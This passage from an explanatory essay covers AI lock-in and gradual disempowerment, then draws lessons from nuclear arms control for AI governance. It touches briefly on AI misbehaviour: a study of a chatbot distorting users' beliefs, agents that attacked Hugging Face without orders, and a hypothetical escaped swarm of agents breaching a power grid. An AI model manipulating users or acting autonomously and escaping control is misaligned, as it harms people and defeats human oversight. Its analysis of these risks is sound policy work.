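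Rival states may be the greatest obstacle to a permanent regime, since each has reason to undermine the others and to copy whatever makes them stronger. Those who fear lock-in reply that the first country to automate research might overtake all its rivals. Or the strongest powers might use AI to make an agreement that none of them could break, and so fix the future for everyone else.

Comparing copies protects a ruler's goals from accidental damage, but not from mistakes in the original, which every copy would share. A rule that made sense in 2040 could be disastrous in 2240. Finnveden and his co-authors can reply that an intelligent system would adapt its methods while keeping its goals. That would help with a new disease or an unexpected enemy, but not if the goals themselves led to ruin. Spare copies in distant places could survive an earthquake or a war, but a weakness in their common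 design might make them all fail.

Some writers who take lock-in seriously also admit that the case for it is weak. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays rely partly on the idea, but he listed it among the series' weakest points in *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes. He called his own treatment of societies that might stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy".

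Gradual disempowerment could also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash, a war or a shortage of computer chips could stop the process while people still had the skills to run things themselves.

People can also keep political power without doing paid work. Pensioners earn little from employment, but parties compete hard for their votes. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and that most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Pensioners also live in countries where other people staff the army and the tax office. These cases show that citizens can keep their rights when a government depends on them less, but they don't show what would happen if it hardly depended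 on them at all.

### What researchers have observed

Nobody has observed either kind of permanent loss, because AI systems that could run a whole economy or army do not exist. One part of the argument for lock-in rests on proven technology, reliable digital copying, but the claims about loyal automated armies and institutions that last for millions of years are still theoretical.

There is some evidence of smaller losses of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. A man who follows a chatbot's bad advice about his marriage can ignore it next time, so his loss of influence is very different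 from losing influence over a government. But the study suggests the two could be linked, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. If AI's share rose for many years while labour's fell, their theory would become more credible. They report that labour's share had long been stable when they wrote, which gives no sign that the process had begun on a large scale.

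### Protecting later people without ruling them

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years, a figure he calculated from mortality tables. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build, and that regular expiry would leave dangerous gaps in the law.

AI makes Jefferson's proposal riskier. Suppose all countries banned superintelligence because nobody could control it, and each generation had a 5 per cent chance of repealing the ban. After ten generations, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one had repealed it, and a single repeal could ruin the future for everyone after it. But a ban that nobody could repeal would bind people who had learned to build superintelligence safely and needed it to stop a plague.

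Some constitutions try to protect later people without settling everything for them. Germany's forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but it allows the German people to replace it entirely by a free decision. In Sweden, parliament normally must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for superintelligence would leave the decision to later people but make it harder for one frightened or greedy government to decide alone.

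A written rule still needs somebody to enforce it. Ball (2026) opens *Introducing Intelligence Age* with Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough against "the encroaching spirit of power". If AI enforced the ban, a government could not simply ignore it. But whoever controlled the enforcing system would have enormous power, and if nobody controlled it, later generations could not correct its mistakes.

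Ball's own remedies raise this problem. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile article in the student paper The Harvard Salient, says he wants clearer limits on what AI systems can do, agreements between industry and government, and perhaps nationalisation, with sensitive information about AI restricted to a trusted few. It argues that this would create a monopoly that taxpayers had to support. The article identifies a real danger, because giving a small group control of AI to prevent a handover to machines would also give that group the means to make its own rule permanent. Governments could reduce the danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve a powerful new system and letting any one of them stop it. One body might wrongly block a useful system, but later people could reverse that decision.

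## Whether the nuclear record is a guide to AI

Governments have spent eighty years trying to limit nuclear weapons, which could destroy them, so people often look to that record for lessons about AI. Nine days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the New York Times published an editorial titled "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again." Prospect quotes its central claim: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wants an international AI treaty with inspections like those in the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, according to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026).

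This hopeful reading is partly right. Governments did limit nuclear weapons, but it took them decades. Their agreements mostly left out what governments could not check, and some have since collapsed.

### From the Baruch Plan to arms reduction

Within days of the attack on Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, the editor of The Nation, wrote that humanity would eventually destroy itself unless an international body with real power controlled the bomb. President Truman wanted the American government to be "trustees of this new force" instead. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recounts that the physicist J. D. Bernal objected in the magazine that control should belong to all humanity.

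In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan close to Kirchwey's idea. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Neither government would take the first risk, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

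Negotiators on AI could face the same problem. A country that is ahead will want inspections before it slows down, while a country that is behind will want the leader to slow down first.

The superpowers had more success in limiting nuclear tests, though only at the second attempt. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history, and the United States resumed within weeks. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy defended it on television, citing the harm fallout might do to even one baby "who may be born long after we are gone".

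That treaty protected future generations from a great deal of radioactive fallout. It did not stop the arms race, because it allowed underground tests, and the superpowers went on to explode more bombs underground than they had in the open air. They had failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. Inspections were needed because a small underground explosion was easy to confuse with an earthquake, whereas a bomb in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can detect from far away.

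The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best evidence for the Times's optimism. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other members renounced the bomb and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The American promise to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also limited the spread, because it gave them less reason to build their own weapons. North Korea left the treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

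The number of warheads fell much later, from more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. An opinion piece in Common Dreams notes that nuclear war was the top public concern in 1985, shortly before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev began to agree on cuts. Public fear may have helped, but the deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended and the United States and the Soviet Union had less to fight about. The United States and China would have to agree on limits to AI while they are still rivals over it.

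### Arsenals and the Doomsday Clock in 2026

The long decline in warheads now hides an increase. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. It appears in the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments. Airforce Technology (2025) gives the institute's figures for a year earlier.

| Warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 |
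|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles, for potential use | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Others, mostly retired and awaiting dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

The total fell by 54 because states dismantled old warheads faster than they added new ones, but the number of usable warheads rose by 131. Missiles and aircraft carry about 4,012 of the usable warheads, according to The Wire (2026). China's arsenal grew from 600 to as many as 620 during the year. All nine nuclear states are modernising their forces, and SIPRI (2026) warns that the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising.

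Arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire in early February 2026. The two governments had already used the one extension it allowed, and by 27 January they had not agreed on a replacement. That day the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine and research group, moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest the Clock has ever been.

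The Doomsday Clock is a symbol, set by the judgement of a board of experts rather than by measurement. The board consults a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). No formula turns their opinions into seconds, so a move from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight does not mean that a catastrophe became 4 or 5 per cent more likely. The Clock also covers more than nuclear war, and University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists climate change, AI and disinformation among the reasons for the latest change. The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the most dangerous fortnight of the Cold War. It is a fair guide to what a group of well-informed people worry about, but a poor guide to whether a child born this year faces more danger than her mother did.

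### Near misses

A darker reading of the same history is that the grandchildren of Kirchwey's readers inherited deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Deterrence depends on both sides knowing whether an attack has begun, and they have sometimes been wrong.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for corroboration, according to KRWG's *Heed the cries for help coming from AI researchers* (2026). He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

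Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might also have waited. But they had only minutes to decide, and relations with Washington were very bad that month because a Soviet fighter had just shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Treaties had done little to prevent this danger, and Petrov's judgement removed it.

Some people are reassured that humanity has survived eight decades with nuclear weapons. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, describes its writer's initial scepticism about AI, which came from practising hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles and later hearing that climate change would kill everyone. R. Jagannathan goes further, arguing that the spread of nuclear weapons does not lead to nuclear war, and thinks it would make little difference to the world if Iran or Saudi Arabia acquired them.

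The record is too short to support so much confidence. Even if the risk of a nuclear attack had been 1 per cent a year, eight decades without one would not be surprising. The long absence of attacks gives later generations a valuable habit of not using these weapons, but each new government can break it.

### Anders on what people cannot imagine

The Times assumes, in the phrase "once it decides to", that a society can recognise a danger well enough to make the decision. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the bomb after Hiroshima, doubted this. He argued that people's power to make things had outgrown their power to imagine the consequences, and called this the "Promethean gap", after Prometheus, the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth.

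Anders argued that people normally restrain themselves because they can imagine the harm they would do. A man who is about to hit someone can picture the injury, and the picture may stop him. If he helps to build a weapon that could kill 100 million people, he can know the number but cannot feel 100 million times as much horror. He may feel less than he would about one injured child. So the feelings that usually prevent harm are weakest when the harm is greatest. Dividing the work among thousands of people weakens them further, because most of them see only a component or a calculation. Anders compared his contemporaries to utopians in reverse, because they could not imagine what they had made, whereas utopians cannot make the world they imagine.

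Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, seems to fit the description. According to Common Dreams, he calculated that a war with the Soviet Union might kill as many as 160 million Americans. Kahn accepted that survivors' descendants might suffer a genetic "penalty" for generations, but thought most of them could still live "normal and happy lives". His critics found this monstrous. But somebody has to ask whether survivors could recover, because Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars depends on the answer. Anders's objection would have been to the idea that calculating such losses is enough to understand them.

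Anders was too pessimistic if he meant that people can't imagine enough to act. Fear of fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty, and many people were afraid in 1985. But people usually pictured a small part of the danger, such as radioactive milk or a sick baby, and fallout was the part that governments managed to ban. Similarly, laws against chatbots that harm children might come long before any limit on superintelligence.

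Prospect adds that no image conveys a loss of control over AI the way the mushroom cloud conveys nuclear war, while AI's promoters describe its benefits vividly, from cured diseases to life on other planets. If Anders was right, this imbalance would make people reluctant to slow down even if they accepted every argument for doing so.

### The bomb and AI compared

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" in an interview with Ezra Klein that the New York Times published on 29 September 2026. Common Dreams also quotes him as saying that it "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he holds this view because he thinks AI crossed two thresholds early in the year, when it became able to help with a crippling cyberattack and with bioterrorism. He said that only states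 used to be able to design a new pathogen, but small groups can now do it with the latest tools.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, mainly for training |
| Verification | Satellites can see silos, and inspectors can measure nuclear material | Satellites can see large data centres but not what the computers are doing |
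| Civilian benefits | Electricity and medical isotopes | Possible uses in most kinds of work |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own nuclear material | Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them |
| Human decision | Somebody has to order a launch | A system may do harm that nobody ordered |

Governments know less about AI than they knew about the bomb because they did not build AI. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), Gates said that officials had plenty of experts on rockets and nuclear weapons but are "really playing catch-up" on AI. Private ownership also gives more people a financial reason to resist limits. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion by the end of the first day. Arms manufacturers also had money at stake, but their main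 customer was the government that would sign any arms treaty.

Inspectors could monitor the training of the most powerful AI models much as they monitor uranium enrichment plants, because training takes very large data centres full of chips that few factories can make. The blog post *Bill Gates* (seemorerocks, 2026) attributes to Gates the argument that satellites can count missile silos or cooling towers but cannot monitor AI. That is true of a model running on a rented computer. Once someone has stolen or published a model, no inspector can recall every copy, so controls on AI would have to work earlier than controls on warheads.

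Civilian uses of nuclear technology have already made nuclear weapons harder to control. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI would be harder to divide into peaceful and dangerous kinds, because the same model might help a biologist develop a vaccine or make a virus deadlier.

The last row of the table shows the most important difference. Even an accidental nuclear war would probably involve somebody who believed a false warning and gave an order, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without one. Deterrence works by threatening a decision-maker with consequences they fear, and nobody knows whether such a threat would restrain an AI system.

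Gates's comparison still goes further than his evidence. Nuclear weapons have killed well over 100,000 people in two attacks, and thousands are ready for use. AI has done nothing comparable. A pathogen designed on a computer becomes a weapon only if someone can make it, keep it alive and spread it. According to The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction*, Gates told NBC that AI could drive events that cause a billion deaths, but that it would be hard to "get to 100%". This suggests that he fears a global catastrophe more than extinction.

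Townhall's *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* (2026) accepts that AI could be a weapon of mass destruction in the wrong hands but argues that AI can also detect and stop attacks. It adds that criminals will ignore regulations, so strict rules might mostly hold back the defenders. The argument is good for software, because a company that finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. It is weaker for disease, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute while people are already infected. Missile defence is a discouraging precedent. Neither superpower could build a system it trusted, and in 1972 they agreed to limit such systems, partly because each new one gave the other side a reason to build more missiles.

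Gates has also become less reassured by the nuclear precedent, though he hasn't abandoned it. In a 2023 blog post quoted by Fortune (2023), he credited the non-proliferation system with preventing the all-out nuclear war his generation had feared. In August 2026 he still wanted an international body with some features of nuclear inspections, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but did not expect one.

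### Why rivals hold back

Cold War strategists used game theory to explain how enemies could restrain themselves without trusting each other. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth applies two of the strategists' games to AI.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides do better if both hold back than if both race, but each is tempted to race. Suppose each side gets 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, a side always scores more by racing, whatever the other does. But if the game continues and the other side responds by racing from then on, the side that raced first gains 2 points once and then loses 2 in every later year. Holding back therefore scores at least as well on average if, each year, there is at least an even chance that the game will go on.

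Kluth thinks repeated play of this kind helped to make deterrence stable. It requires further rounds, and it requires each side to notice cheating, which is harder with AI than with missiles. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good expects no later rounds, so it has a strong reason to race. Belief in permanent lock-in could therefore make the race more dangerous even if the belief is false.

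Kluth prefers to compare the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither wants a fire, but either might start one by accident while trying to frighten the other. That also fairly describes the Cuban missile crisis, so the Cold War was less stable than the first game suggests. The AI race may be worse in one respect, because drivers in Chicken know that a crash will hurt them, whereas the head of an AI company may sincerely believe that his system is safe.

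### AI in nuclear warning and command

The risks from AI and nuclear weapons would combine if an AI system took over part of Petrov's job. The RAND researchers' reassurance about present safeguards, reported by the Los Angeles Times, holds only while AI stays out of the chain of decisions. Armies have an obvious reason to bring it in, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a computer can compare satellite and radar reports much faster than people can.

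AI might well make warnings more accurate, for example by learning to tell sunlight from a rocket. But real attacks are so rare that even an accurate system's alarms would mostly be false. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm about every 27 years. Only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that would rise to about 21 per cent, so nearly four in five alarms would still be false. An officer who had never seen the system make a mistake might find it much harder than Petrov did to disbelieve an alarm.

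SIPRI lists the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, especially missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, as one of the most destabilising developments. These new weapons add to the confusion because even software that tracked one perfectly might not be able to identify its warhead.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political promises with no inspections. The American–Chinese promise is narrower, because a president could keep it by making the final decision personally, even after AI had selected the evidence, judged it reliable and recommended a response.

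### The accord and the dialogue of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gates told Klein that relying on the industry to regulate itself was "just insane".

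The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 suggests that a voluntary promise can be useful even if it does not last. Each government was free to resume testing whenever it thought that would help it, and eventually one did. But diplomats spent the pause negotiating over how to detect tests, and their work made the 1963 treaty easier to reach. The AI companies' accord could be useful in the same way if auditors learn how to examine powerful systems and Congress then requires companies to give them access. The accord is weaker than the test pause in one respect, because the companies agreed to have their work checked but did not agree to stop any of it.

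Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be valuable if an escaped swarm of AI agents broke into a foreign power grid. But it does not limit what either side builds, and the superpowers took another nine years to agree on their first limits on long-range missiles, by which time each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

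Governments may not have nine years to act on AI, and satellites cannot count what matters most about it. As a first step, American and Chinese officials could build on the promise their presidents made in 2024 by telling each other which parts of nuclear warning they have already given to AI and which they will leave to people.
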